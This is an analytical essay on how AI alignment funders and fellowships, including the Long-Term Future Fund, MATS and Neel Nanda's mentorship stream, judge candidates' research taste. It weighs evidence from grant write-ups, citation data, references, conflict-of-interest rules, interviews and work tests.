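Past work shows judgement most obviously when the researcher chose the problem without direction. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) covers 27 grants and dates from when the fund's managers still published their reasons at length. One grant gave $80,401 to Tegan McCaslin, an independent researcher who had compared the brains of birds and primates, and biological evolution with deep learning, for clues about future AI. Daniel Eth, who recommended the grant, thought that these questions were important and that academics would avoid them as too speculative. He took her choice of questions as evidence of good research judgement,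 though he criticised both projects for drawing on very few data points. With a supervised paper, an assessor could seldom separate the choice of problem from the execution so clearly.

Independent work can also be misleading evidence of taste. A researcher without a lab may choose a question because it needs no equipment, or take it from a public list of open problems. Eth still had to decide for himself that the questions were important, and experienced researchers often disagree about that.

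Predictions written before the results are harder to fake. Suppose a candidate wrote in March that a lie-detecting probe's accuracy would fall from 95% to about 60% on lies the model wasn't prompted to tell, and explained why. If it fell to 62% in May, the candidate evidently understood something about the probe, even if someone else chose the project. One success could be luck, so the assessor should ask for a run of predictions, including the misses. The assessor should also find out what colleagues expected at the time, since a person can look well calibrated by predicting only obvious results, such as bigger models scoring higher. Few junior researchers keep such notes. A reputation for forecasting is a weaker substitute, because people can forecast elections well without knowing which experiment to run next. Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's managers, counted it in David Manheim's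 favour that he was a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

Dropped projects don't appear on a publication list, so assessors have to ask about them. In a useful answer, the candidate names the result that changed their mind and says how soon they acted on it ("a simple baseline matched our method in the third week, so we stopped"). But the candidate is explaining the decision in hindsight. They may have stopped because the money ran out, or they may tend to give up on projects too early. Dated notes or the history of a code repository are better evidence than the candidate's account.

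Assessors can judge negative results by how the candidate told a wrong idea from a broken experiment. The candidate might have tried the method on a case where it had to work, or rerun the experiment to see how much the result varied. Negative results mislead because weak execution produces so many of them, and because a frank write-up can make work on a question not worth asking look rigorous. Some researchers also have no negative results to show because an employer didn't let them publish.

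Assessors are drawn to work that looked odd when it began, because the candidate can't have been following the crowd, but they mostly hear about the odd projects that worked. If 400 people each try an odd project and one in twenty succeeds by luck, 20 people will seem to have exceptional judgement.

It helps if an assessor recorded their doubts at the start, as Habryka did with Alexander Turner. The fund gave Turner $30,000 in 2019 and two more grants by 2021, for research that included impact measures, which are ways of penalising an AI system for side effects. In 2019 Habryka thought this line of work was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems of alignment. But he endorsed how Turner worked, noting for instance that Turner had started on important sub-problems early and had asked for criticism in public. He also said he wouldn't have recommended the grant unless other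 researchers whose judgement he trusted had been excited about the research. By September 2020 Habryka was still sceptical but wrote that Turner's results had made him more open to the approach. This shift is better evidence than continued approval from an early enthusiast would have been, although Habryka had by then staked some of his credibility on the first grant.

### Two grants from 2021

Assessors often can't judge most of a candidate's record. Adam Shimi had just finished a doctorate in distributed computing, the theory of many computers working together, when he asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $60,000 to spend a year on alignment. Adam Gleave, who wrote up the grant, was concerned that Shimi's papers had only six citations. He noted that they had appeared at reasonable conferences, including a leading one in the field, but said he didn't know the area well enough to judge them.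 He relied mainly on his impression of Shimi's recent writing about AI, especially a literature review on goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal.

This was sensible, because a paper deserves almost no weight if the assessor's opinion of it would be close to noise, however many years it took to write. But it left a short record to judge, and the piece Gleave praised most was a review. A good review shows that the author understands other people's questions and can put them in order, but it doesn't show that the author picks good questions. Gleave acknowledged that Shimi's record in AI safety was too brief for confidence. He relied partly on other support, including Shimi's doctoral research experience and about an hour a week of mentoring from Evan Hubinger, a researcher and temporary manager of the fund who took no part in the final discussion or vote.

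Gleave was similarly careful with an impressive record. An anonymous doctoral student had been joint first author of a *Science* paper about government measures against COVID-19, which is very unusual in machine learning. Gleave gave the student credit for it, but thought that the topical subject had helped and that the feat might be hard to repeat. He was intuitively applying shrinkage, which pulls an extreme estimate toward the average.

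John Wentworth, an independent researcher, had a much longer record that the managers could read for themselves, as he had published many articles on the Alignment Forum. He asked for $35,000 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly the idea that a trained AI will arrive at many of the same concepts as humans because those concepts are natural features of the world. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score, a fifth gave a lower one, and the sixth didn't score it.

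Hubinger found the project exciting but wrote that he would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't. He wanted researchers who had shown they could do good work to have "a sort of tenure", so that they would feel free to pursue ideas that others didn't find exciting. This policy is somewhat justified, because many pieces of work chosen without a supervisor should count for more than a manager's reaction to one proposal.

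It gives less support to the claim that the earlier work was good. The evidence for that was Hubinger's own opinion and the approval of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who work on similar theoretical questions. They knew the subject well enough to judge the work, but would have been unlikely to notice if the whole approach was a mistake. Hubinger extended the tenure argument further in a grant of $3,273 to David Reber. He had mixed feelings about Reber's project, but relied on the good record of Michael Cohen, the researcher with whom Reber planned to work. The grant was small and Hubinger was open about relying on Cohen's record, but in doing so he knowingly accepted the attribution problem.

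Wentworth kept working on natural abstraction and later mentored MATS fellows, and Shimi joined Conjecture, an alignment company. This shows that other assessors kept choosing them. Whether natural abstraction was a good problem to pick depends on whether the hypothesis is true and useful, and neither the four top scores nor Wentworth's later prominence settles that.

### Publications and citations in alignment

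Publication and citation counts would miss most of the work of researchers like Wentworth, who publish mainly on a forum, though assessors without the time or expertise to read a candidate's work may be tempted to use them. In mathematics, another theoretical field, Simkin looked for winners of the highest honours in a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists and found only 22 of 60 Fields Medal recipients and 6 of 22 Abel Prize winners. Citations did carry some information, since fewer than 1% of mathematicians in general were on the list, but using the list as a filter would have rejected most of the prizewinners.

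Among newcomers to alignment, citation counts mostly reflect how long ago someone started. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports an average of 33 citations for fellows whose latest cohort was 6.0, who had roughly two years to publish, and about two for those from cohort 9.0, who had about six months. Only about one in seven of the cohort 9.0 fellows had published anything.

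MATS has also tested whether applicants' past publications predict how they do later, but its documents contain conflicting findings. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, reviewers scored each applicant's publication record. The overview of the analyses calls these scores the "most consistent signal across cohorts" and recommends keeping them. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* also concludes that they predict both mentor evaluations and later publications. Yet the MATS analysis of mentor evaluations found that no feature of the applications was a strong predictor in all three cohorts it examined.

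On mentor evaluations, the more cautious conclusion is better. Reviewers scored publication records in only two of the three cohorts, so that score could not have been a consistent predictor across all three. Application features together accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0. The analysis's summary figure of less than 25% doesn't match its own results for the last two cohorts. But with about seven features and fewer than 70 fellows in each cohort, even useless features would have accounted for more than 10% by chance. Some of the reviewers' scores may well have helped predict the ratings, since the percentages were higher in the cohorts that had them. But the analysis singles out only the score for research independence as promising, and research independence is closer to taste than a list of papers is.

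The evidence on later publications is weaker than it first appears. In cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the publication score contributed more than any other feature to predicting which fellows would publish. MATS calls this unsurprising, because the score uses people's past publications to predict future ones. Part C cites AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 in support of the score, but these come from models that used all the available features. Two of the four models, for cohorts 6.0 and 7.0, had no publication score, and they did about as well (0.72 and 0.76) as the two that had it (0.78 and 0.75). The samples are also tiny. Cohort 8.0 had 21 fellows, and its AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.97. MATS tested each model on the same fellows used to build it, so all four AUCs are probably too high.

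Neither outcome measures taste. A fellow counts as published after one paper of any quality, on a question that the mentor may have chosen. Mentor evaluations reflect more of what a mentor sees from day to day, but MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* attributes the similarity of the four ratings to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. MATS could measure taste better by asking reviewers who don't know the fellows whether the questions in the fellows' papers were worth asking. It would need several reviewers for each paper because experienced researchers agree so little on a first reading.

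## References, vouching and trust networks

Someone who supervised a candidate can often answer questions that a publication list leaves open. Suppose a paper reports that a lie-detecting probe fails on lies the model wasn't prompted to tell. A referee who was there may remember that the candidate suggested the test, that the supervisor thought it was a distraction, and that the candidate caught a labelling error behind an earlier, more exciting result. A referee who worked with the candidate for several months will also have seen the weeks when nothing worked.

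Referees can compare people too. "Excellent" means little, but "the third best at choosing experiments of the fifteen beginners I have supervised" means a good deal. Even so, a mentor who set the project may have watched the candidate choose experiments without ever seeing them choose a problem. An assessor should therefore ask for particular decisions and who made them. (Referees may also favour people who share their views on alignment.)

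References include formal letters and vouches, which are informal recommendations on which the referee stakes their own reputation, often in a short message to someone they know. In MATS's 23 interviews, employers relied most on having worked with the candidate or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. They considered this much better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Interviewees had little use for ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". They wanted calibrated references from people whose standards they knew. One proposal was for every fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed of execution, communication and independence.

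The interviews show what employers trust but not whether it works, because an employer who hires only people with strong vouches never sees how the others would have done.

### How much praise should change an assessor's mind

Bayes' rule gives the value of a vouch, if the assessor knows how freely the referee praises people. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after praise = odds before × (chance of praising a candidate above the bar ÷ chance of praising one below it)

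Suppose 10% of candidates are above the bar, and a discerning referee praises 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Among 100 candidates, the referee would praise 8 of the 10 who are above the bar and 18 of the other 90. A praised candidate then has an 8 in 26 (31%) chance of being above the bar, and the odds have risen from 1:9 to 4:9. The table shows this case and some variations, all with invented numbers.

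| What the assessor hears | Chance that the candidate is above the bar |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Praise from one discerning referee | 31% |
| Praise from two independent discerning referees | 64% |
| The same, but the second only repeats the first | 31% |
| The same, but the second repeats the first half the time | 40% |
| Praise from two discerning referees whom the candidate picked from five | 30% |
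| Praise from a generous referee (95% of good candidates, 85% of the rest) | 11% |
| A discerning referee withholds praise | 3% |

The generous referee praises nearly every good candidate, but this praise is almost useless because they praise nearly everyone else too. It would take praise from twelve or thirteen independent referees like this to equal praise from one discerning referee. The generous referee's silence is more informative, and would lower a candidate's chance of being good from 10% to about 4%.

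"Independent" here means that the referees' mistakes are unrelated. Two referees who each watched the candidate closely will often agree because they are both right, and they still count as independent. Referees are not independent when both formed their opinion at the same weekly meeting, or when one has only heard the other speak well of the candidate. Asking "did you see this yourself?" is easy and can be the difference between 31% and 64%.

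The row about picking two referees from five surprised me less than it might surprise a busy assessor.

If a candidate knows who will praise them and lists only those people, two of their references are roughly as informative as one from a referee the assessor chose. Almost every good candidate can find two such referees among five, but so can about 26% of other candidates. An assessor can avoid this problem by contacting former supervisors the candidate didn't list, with the candidate's permission.

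### What research on letters has found

No study has measured how often referees in alignment praise good and bad candidates. The nearest evidence comes from university admissions. *A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) combined the existing studies and found that letters were positively but weakly related to grades, performance ratings and other outcomes. Letters added some information about who would finish a degree, an outcome that depends heavily on motivation.

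NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014), a psychologist's commentary on the work, points out that even this addition was small. Most of the analyses drew on only five or six studies, so the estimates are imprecise. The studies also had to turn each letter into a number, whereas most readers form a general impression and mix it with their other impressions, which may waste what little information the letters offer. The psychologist recommends scoring each letter, say from 1 to 10, and averaging that score with the other evidence, and adds that there is even less research on letters and job performance.

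Some features of a letter may matter more than its general warmth. In *What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* (2014), students were more likely to enter a medical honour society if a referee called them "the best" among their peers, or if they had a letter from an employer or supervisor. Students whose letters included comments that weren't positive were more likely to finish near the bottom of the class. Very few other features predicted performance, so some of these links could be due to chance, but they fit the idea that a referee should have supervised the candidate and should compare the candidate with others.

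*Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022), the most detailed study of referees, examined 6,320 applications to a leading economics doctoral programme. Each referee wrote a letter and filled in a form rating the applicant's research potential and three other qualities, with options from "Exceptional" down to "Top 50%". Over half of the ratings put the applicant in the top 5%. That is less implausible than it sounds, because applicants to such a programme are unusually strong, but it gives a reader little help in telling them apart. Referees also disagreed widely about the same applicant.

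A form with separate boxes doesn't make referees discerning, which is a concern for the proposed mentor evaluations in alignment. The four ratings that MATS mentors already give mostly reflect one overall impression, and mentors might rate more generously once their ratings decided who got a job. Asking mentors where a fellow ranks among everyone they have supervised would help, as would showing employers all of the mentor's past ratings.

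Bai and colleagues could make this kind of comparison for referees who wrote more than once. The 7% of referees who wrote five or more letters supplied 31% of the evaluations. On average, repeat referees rated similar applicants lower than one-off referees did, and their ratings rose more steeply with test scores. Bai and colleagues conclude that repeat referees are more informative. This is plausible, but test scores accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings from either group, so repeat referees may simply have used more of the scale. Repeat referees were also better known, so an admissions committee may have been responding to the referee's name. More than half of those who wrote five or more letters were in the top tenth of a ranking of economists, against 12% of those who wrote one.

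Referees' opinions did predict later hiring. Bai and colleagues combined the ratings and features of the letters into one score, and followed 2,456 applicants for five or six years. Applicants with higher scores were more likely to get a post at a top-ten economics department, even after accounting for the rank of their doctoral programme. Test scores no longer predicted this after the same adjustment. However, only 52 people got such posts, and the committees that hired them also read references. The result shows that referees can spot people whom later assessors will want, but not whether they can spot people who will do good research.

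### Referees in the MATS data

MATS let applicants for its summer 2026 cohort name up to two referees and used an AI model to sort the referees by type. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of other applicants.

Part of that gap comes from unfinished applications. MATS collected references at the second stage, and 412 applicants had none on record. Mentors ranked three of them. Leaving those 412 out raises the comparison figure from 7.2% to 8.9%. Among the 791 empirical-track applicants who reached the streams, having a referee from a safety organisation predicted ranking with an AUC of only 0.57. For a yes-or-no feature, this means that ranked applicants were about 14 percentage points more likely than unranked ones to have such a referee. Mentors could read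 the references before ranking anyone, so having such a referee may have predicted their choices partly by influencing them.

In the analysis's own table, mentors ranked 12.2% of applicants with a referee from a government or policy organisation and 8.3% of those without. Yet the text claims that such referees go with lower odds of being ranked, and offers reasons why. "Other industry" was the only referee type whose applicants were ranked less often than those without one, at 4.4% against 9.2%.

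MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examines whether the type of referee predicted performance during the fellowship for 86 fellows in the previous cohort. The 32 with a referee from a safety organisation averaged 7.65 in their mentors' ratings, and the other 54 averaged 7.31. But among the 59 fellows who also had scores from the application review, those scores accounted for 18.3% of the variation in mentors' ratings, and adding the type of referee left the figure at 18.3%. The reviewers had already picked up whatever a connection to a safety organisation indicated, perhaps when they scored applicants' motivation.

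The results for academic referees in AI and machine learning show how unsteady these numbers are. Applicants with such a referee were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be ranked in the summer 2026 cohort. In the previous cohort, mentors rated fellows with one 0.49 points lower than fellows without one, a bigger difference than the one for referees from safety organisations. This difference might be due to chance, since MATS compared several types of referee in small groups. Selection might also explain it, because if assessors gave applicants credit for a well-placed professor, the fellows who got in without one would have needed to be better in other ways.

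MATS recorded only where the referees worked and did not analyse what they wrote, so a lukewarm reference from a safety organisation counted the same as a glowing one. The data therefore provide some evidence about the value of knowing people in the field, but almost none about the value of a vouch.

### Hiring by referral

Employee referrals are closer to vouching, and *Referral Hire Presence* (Pieper et al.) cites estimates that employers fill 30% to 50% of their openings this way. Burks, Cowgill and colleagues studied referred workers in call centres, trucking and high-tech firms. They found that these workers brought in substantially higher profits per worker, but the difference came from those referred by highly productive employees. If research is similar, an assessor should consider the quality of the referee's own work before their enthusiasm for the candidate.

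A referee's incentives also matter. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) introduced referral programmes at random in the stores of a grocery chain. Larger bonuses brought in more referrals, but worse ones. Having a programme reduced staff turnover by 15%. Most of the reduction came from workers who had not been referred, who apparently stayed longer because they liked having a say in hiring. So a firm can benefit from a referral programme even when referrers aren't especially good judges. Fellowship mentors have a stake in the outcome even without a cash bonus, because a mentor whose fellows get good jobs will attract better fellows next time.

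Lower turnover among referred workers in grocery stores and call centres is weak evidence that referrals identify alignment researchers with good taste, because the work is very different and turnover does not measure taste. *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries* (Hoffman, 2017) also lists drawbacks that would apply in any field, including nepotism and a disadvantage for under-represented minorities.

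### When the assessor knows the candidate

In a small field, the person who can best vouch for a candidate often also decides whether to hire or fund them. Spanish academic promotions offer an unusually clean test of how such connections affect decisions, because officials chose committee members by lottery between 2002 and 2006. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2012) uses records of 967 competitions to compare candidates whose committees happened to include someone they knew with candidates whose committees didn't.

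Having their thesis adviser or a co-author drawn as an evaluator raised candidates' chances of promotion by 78%. With about ten candidates for each position, that would raise an average candidate's chances from roughly one in ten to nearly one in five. A colleague from the same university raised the chances by 35%, and a weak tie, such as a professor who had once sat on a thesis committee with the candidate, raised them by 19%.

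Zinovyeva and Bagues then looked at the publications of the candidates who were promoted. Those with a weak tie on the committee published more over the next five years than other successful candidates, so their acquaintances had probably known something useful about them. Those with an adviser, co-author or colleague on the committee had weaker research records before and after promotion. Their supporters may have valued qualities that don't appear in publications, such as helpfulness to colleagues, but Zinovyeva and Bagues doubt that this explains such a large advantage. In the published version (2015), they conclude that for these close ties, bias outweighs any gain in information.

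Connections can do more good than harm. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied grant review at the US National Institutes of Health and found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so insisting on impartial reviewers might lower the quality of the research funded. This is compatible with the finding from Spain, because working in the same area is more like the weak ties there than like having supervised someone's thesis.

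A former adviser is an excellent source of facts about a candidate but a poor choice to cast the deciding vote. Relying on advisers to step aside voluntarily is unlikely to be enough. Of 832 Spanish professors drawn to assess their own doctoral students, only 22 resigned from the committee.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's argument about recusal

The usual remedy is recusal, in which a conflicted assessor takes no part in the decision. The draft *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*, which Long-Term Future Fund manager Oliver Habryka published for discussion, uses recusal sparingly. A manager would have to step aside if the applicant were a close relative or a current or recent romantic partner. The manager would only have to disclose sharing a house with an applicant, spending about four hours a month with them as a close friend, or working with them on a significant project. Managers would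 not have to disclose ordinary friendships or step aside because of them.

Several readers thought this was too lax. One argued that managers should recuse themselves when the applicant is a close friend or active collaborator, and that little would be lost because they could still tell the other managers what they knew. Another wanted managers with no connection to the applicant to research the application and make the decision, so that the fund wouldn't unfairly favour people who were already "in the community".

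Habryka replied that for most grants only one or two managers understood the project well enough to judge it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. All the managers were part-time, and the whole group could spend at most about an hour on each grant. If the one expert recused themselves, either the grant would fail or the others would approve it on the expert's word, with less accountability than if the expert had voted openly. Strict recusal would also punish applicants for having worked with a grantmaker. When a grant's only strong supporters had a mild conflict of interest, the fund usually sought more references and other outside evidence but still counted their votes.

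His point about time became stronger as the fund grew. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, the fund's former chair reports that it received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023, of which it supported 263. Spending an hour on each of those grants would have taken the group about five hours a week in total, not counting time spent on rejected applications.

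But the argument explains why recusal is difficult for a part-time committee, and doesn't show that the conflicted manager's vote is reliable. The Spanish evidence suggests that the vote is often unreliable when the manager and applicant have close ties. Extra references are a sensible compromise, provided they come from people who don't owe the applicant or the manager anything.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had defended close ties on different grounds. A reader quoted its view that a funder looking for a few great successes would lose more than it gained by avoiding conflicts of interest too strictly, even though "it's difficult to disentangle the case for a grant from the relationships around it". Another reader objected when the organisation decided to stop disclosing most conflicts, because outsiders now had to assume that any grant might be biased. Disclosure lets donors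 take a bias into account, even though it doesn't remove it.

The Long-Term Future Fund's grant to Adam Shimi shows how a mild form of recusal can work. Shimi's mentor, Evan Hubinger, did not vote, so people with less at stake made the decision, but the fund could still use the information his involvement provided.

### Shared sources and missing outsiders

Trust networks can make one opinion look like several. If a candidate approaches four funders and three of them defer to the fourth, the four rejections reflect one judgement. A fifth funder who hears about the rejections may wrongly conclude that the candidate has been thoroughly examined. Gleave tried to avoid this error when he assessed Amon Elders, who wanted money for a doctorate. He was generally wary of such requests, because good students can usually find funding elsewhere and the fund would mostly see those others had turned down.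 But Elders had been ineligible for most other sources, so his lack of other funding was weak evidence about him, and Gleave recommended the grant.

The network also misses good people whom nobody in it knows. Suppose that 200 people apply, 40 of them have a discerning referee the assessor trusts, and 10% of each group is good enough to fund or hire. The referees will praise about ten of the 40, and about three of those ten will be good enough. An assessor who interviews only the praised candidates will never meet the 16 good ones among the other 160. Unlike silence from a referee the assessor knows, their lack of a vouch isn't evidence against them, but it has the same effect when places are scarce.

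In Bai and colleagues' data, among applicants with similar test scores and ratings, those whose three referees had all written several letters had more than four times the odds of admission of those whose referees had each written only one. Nearly half of the applicants from the most selective American universities had three repeat referees, a larger share than in the whole pool. Exclusion can begin before anyone applies. Li told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural institution may decide not to enter a field that looks "clubby". Gleave wrote in 2021 that AI safety drew heavily on the effective altruism community and was failing to reach a much larger pool of AI researchers outside it.

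MATS seems at least partly open to applicants without a referee from an AI safety organisation. Of the 189 applicants whom mentors ranked for summer 2026, 140 had none.

Employers can reasonably argue that a bad hire takes up months of a senior researcher's attention, which is already scarce. To gain more than they lose on average, an assessor should accept a candidate only if the chance that the candidate is good exceeds loss ÷ (gain + loss), where the gain is what a good hire contributes and the loss is the harm a bad one does. If the two are equal, the chance must exceed 50%. In the earlier example, one discerning vouch wouldn't be enough, but two independent ones would. For a funder who expects a success to do nine times as much good as a failure does harm, the threshold is 10%, which an average applicant with no referee would meet.

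Such a funder can't pay for everyone, but it has much less reason than an employer to require that someone vouch for an applicant. It could reserve a few grants each round for promising applicants whom nobody in the field knows, then compare their work with that of recommended applicants.

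## Work tests and interviews

Work tests and research interviews let applicants who are unknown in the field show how they do research, without needing a famous supervisor or a friendly referee. In a work test, the applicant does a task that resembles the job, and in a good research interview they do much the same out loud. But the assessor sees hours of work instead of years, usually on a problem the assessor picked, so these methods can easily miss how well the applicant chooses what to work on, which is part of taste.

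### What interviewers ask

In a guide for candidates, Yong and Joseph, a former fellow and a fellowship manager, explain what AI safety interviewers look for. They write from experience and have no data on which questions identify good researchers.

In a research brainstorm, the candidate gets an open question with no agreed answer, such as how to detect deceptive alignment (a model behaving well in training only because it expects to gain from doing so). Strong candidates explain how they understand the question, work out what they would need to know, propose a concrete first step and admit what they are unsure about, while weak ones just recite the right concepts. The format favours quick talkers, and an interviewer can't easily tell an original idea from one the candidate read last week. Nobody runs the proposed experiment during the interview, so a plan that would soon fail in practice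 can still sound excellent.

Some interviewers ask about taste directly, for example which alignment problems are most neglected or what the candidate would work on if hired. Here the candidate at least chooses the problem, though they may have prepared the answer with help. Their reaction to objections is harder to rehearse. According to Yong and Joseph, interviewers often want to see whether a candidate holds firm against a poor objection and gives way to a good one. That only works if the interviewer can tell which is which, so it would help to write both objections in advance and check them with a colleague. (The guide also warns that a team may be judging how well the candidate's interests match its own.)

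Questions about a past project can show some of what a publication list leaves out. The interviewer asks why the candidate designed the experiment that way, what surprised them and what they would do next. Candidates rehearse these answers too, so asking about small decisions is often more revealing than asking about big ones. Someone who ran the project can usually say why it used 500 examples and not 5,000, even if the reason isn't a good one. The interviewer still hears only the candidate's account, and a candidate with an excellent supervisor can repeat the supervisor's reasons.

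Asking every candidate to critique the same paper makes comparison easier. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a 25-minute interview with OpenAI's safety team, in which the applicant presented a paper received the day before and then discussed research interests. The presentation went very well after about ten hours of preparation, but the applicant was less ready when the interviewer brought up an essay from the application. An assessor who wants to know how someone thinks without that much preparation should probably give more weight to the discussion. Neither part shows whether someone who criticises other people's experiments well can also think of good ones.

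### A plan with a flaw in it

Suppose a candidate has 45 minutes to assess an invented plan. A team wants to make a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whatever the user says. It will train the model on 2,000 dialogues in which the assistant politely corrects a user's false claim, then test it on 500 new dialogues of the same kind. The model currently corrects 35% of the false claims. If that rises above 55%, the team will conclude that the model has become more honest and spend three months scaling up the method. The candidate has to say whether the team should go ahead and what it should do first.

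A weak answer misses the main problem. The candidate objects that 500 dialogues is a small sample, but it is large enough, since a result of 80% would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The candidate also suggests trying several models, reporting confidence intervals, checking that the result generalises and using interpretability to see whether the model has "really" become honest. These suggestions are reasonable, but together they would take months.

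In a strong answer, the candidate notices that the user is wrong in every test dialogue, so a model that had learned to disagree with everyone would get full marks. The candidate proposes spending an afternoon writing 100 dialogues in which the user is right. Suppose the original model rejects 35% of false claims and 5% of true ones, and the trained model rejects 80% and 45%. The gap between the two rates has grown only from 30 points to 35, so most of the apparent improvement comes from the model disagreeing more often in general. The candidate says this result would be a reason to stop, but that it would make sense to continue if the rejection rate for true claims stayed near 5%.

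Another candidate spots the same flaw but recommends going ahead. If the model will only check drafts that a person rereads anyway, a needless objection wastes a few seconds and a missed error might cost days. This candidate would run the extra test while the scaling-up began, and would stop if users started ignoring the objections. The grader may disagree, but the answer deserves as many marks as the previous one. A grading sheet can allow for this by having no row for the recommendation:

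| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other explanations | None | A general worry, such as "it may not generalise" | A specific way to get this result even if the team's claim is false |
| Next step | A list in no order | A sensible test, but no reason to do it first | A cheap test that would separate the explanations |
| Meaning of the results | Not stated | What a good result would show | What the team should do after each likely result |
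| Confidence | Equally sure of everything | General caveats | The least certain judgement, and what would change it |

The weak answer gets 1 point out of 8, for raising a concern about generalising. The other two each get at least 6, depending on how they handle their own uncertainty. Graders should also give credit for a real flaw that the test's designer didn't plant. Before using the sheet, two graders could mark the same ten answers separately and rewrite any row they often disagree on.

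A work test that asks candidates to critique research plans should include some sound plans. If every plan has a fatal flaw, a candidate who condemns everything will do well.

### Neel Nanda's research task

Take-home research is closer to the job. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses it to choose the people he mentors through MATS. For the round that closed in August 2025, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, working on an interpretability problem of their choice. They could read for as long as they liked beforehand and take up to two extra hours to write a summary.

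Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. It states a hypothesis, presents evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. His criteria are clear writing, taste, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism. By taste he means choosing interesting problems and making good decisions. Applicants can choose their own question, which few other tests allow. But he also publishes a long list of suggested problems, and an applicant who takes one from the list gives less evidence of taste than one who finds their own.

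Nanda prefers the task to credentials because he wants the most promising people, including those who don't look impressive on paper. In one cohort, five of his eight fellows had done very little interpretability research before, so he is willing to overlook a thin CV. Whether the task picks better researchers than a CV would is still unknown, because nobody has followed the people he rejected, and Nanda calls the process very noisy. Nearly all of his recent fellows have published a paper at a leading machine-learning conference, but under his supervision.

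A hundred applicants together spend between 1,200 and 2,000 hours on the task, and the upper figure is about a full working year. Nanda tries to make the time worthwhile even for those he turns down, and says that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed the task enough to pursue research. That probably doesn't help a parent with a full-time job, who may never start it. The ordinary MATS process isn't necessarily quicker for those who get far. The applicant to OpenAI's stream spent 35 to 40 hours on it, including more than 20 on essays for nine streams. But the first stage took only about two of those hours, so people whom MATS rejected early spent much less time.

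About 32 of Nanda's applicants go on to a five-week online trial with a stipend. They spend three weeks preparing part-time and two weeks on a full-time research sprint in pairs, and he chooses about eight mainly on the strength of the sprint. A paid trial shows what people do when an idea fails on the third day, which no interview can. It also brings back the problem of joint work, since one member of a pair may have had all the ideas. The format suits people who can leave their jobs for two weeks and who cope well with competition, and Nanda warns that some find it very stressful. (A whole fellowship can serve as a longer trial of the same kind.)

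The next round, for summer 2026, kept the same numbers. According to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025), applications closed on 23 December, about 32 people would take part in the trial from 2 February to 6 March, and about eight would join the 12-week programme in June. MATS's page *Neel Nanda* now lists his stream among those for the Winter 2027 cohort and says he has worked with about 60 fellows.

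MATS has compared Nanda's choices with its own for the summer 2026 cohort, in which 23 of his trainees also went through the central process. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 of the 23 failed to advance on their applications. Mentors still ranked eight of those 14 (57%), and five of the nine who had advanced (56%). MATS concludes that the composite score had correctly identified the 14 as below the bar, but this is circular, because the composite score sets the bar. Nanda may have ranked some of the eight himself, which would make the comparison less independent. Even then, the results suggest that what he saw in the trainees over five weeks had little to do with a language model's assessment of their applications, although 23 people are too few to be sure.

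### The MATS research-taste test

MATS has also tried to measure taste with a test that takes about an hour and a half. The test for the summer 2026 cohort described a fictional AI research scenario involving nanobots, and applicants had to assess a possible research direction. An applicant for the following cohort took a similar test and had to come up with hypotheses and decide which follow-ups to prioritise. It seemed to reward people who weren't overconfident and didn't read too much into irrelevant details.

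MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers the 393 empirical-track applicants who took the test. Among these applicants, test scores predicted whom mentors would rank (AUC 0.634), as did composite scores (AUC 0.624). The table breaks the results down by applicants' grades.

| Grade | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
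| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The test looks most useful alongside the composite score, because the two were almost uncorrelated (0.03). If scores follow a bell curve, combining two unrelated measures of this strength should give an AUC of about 0.68. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports 0.669 for the combination, an improvement of 0.045 on the composite score alone. The confidence interval for the improvement runs from −0.005 to 0.095, and MATS concludes that no extra signal substantially improves on the composite. That seems a little harsh, since the improvement is about what a useful and independent test would produce, though the sample is too small to confirm that the improvement is real.

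Including the 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI also makes the test look slightly worse than it was, because they scored highly but mentors mostly avoided them. The AUC is 0.63 for the four ordinary grades without these applicants, and 0.60 if they are added to the top grade, where their scores would place them.

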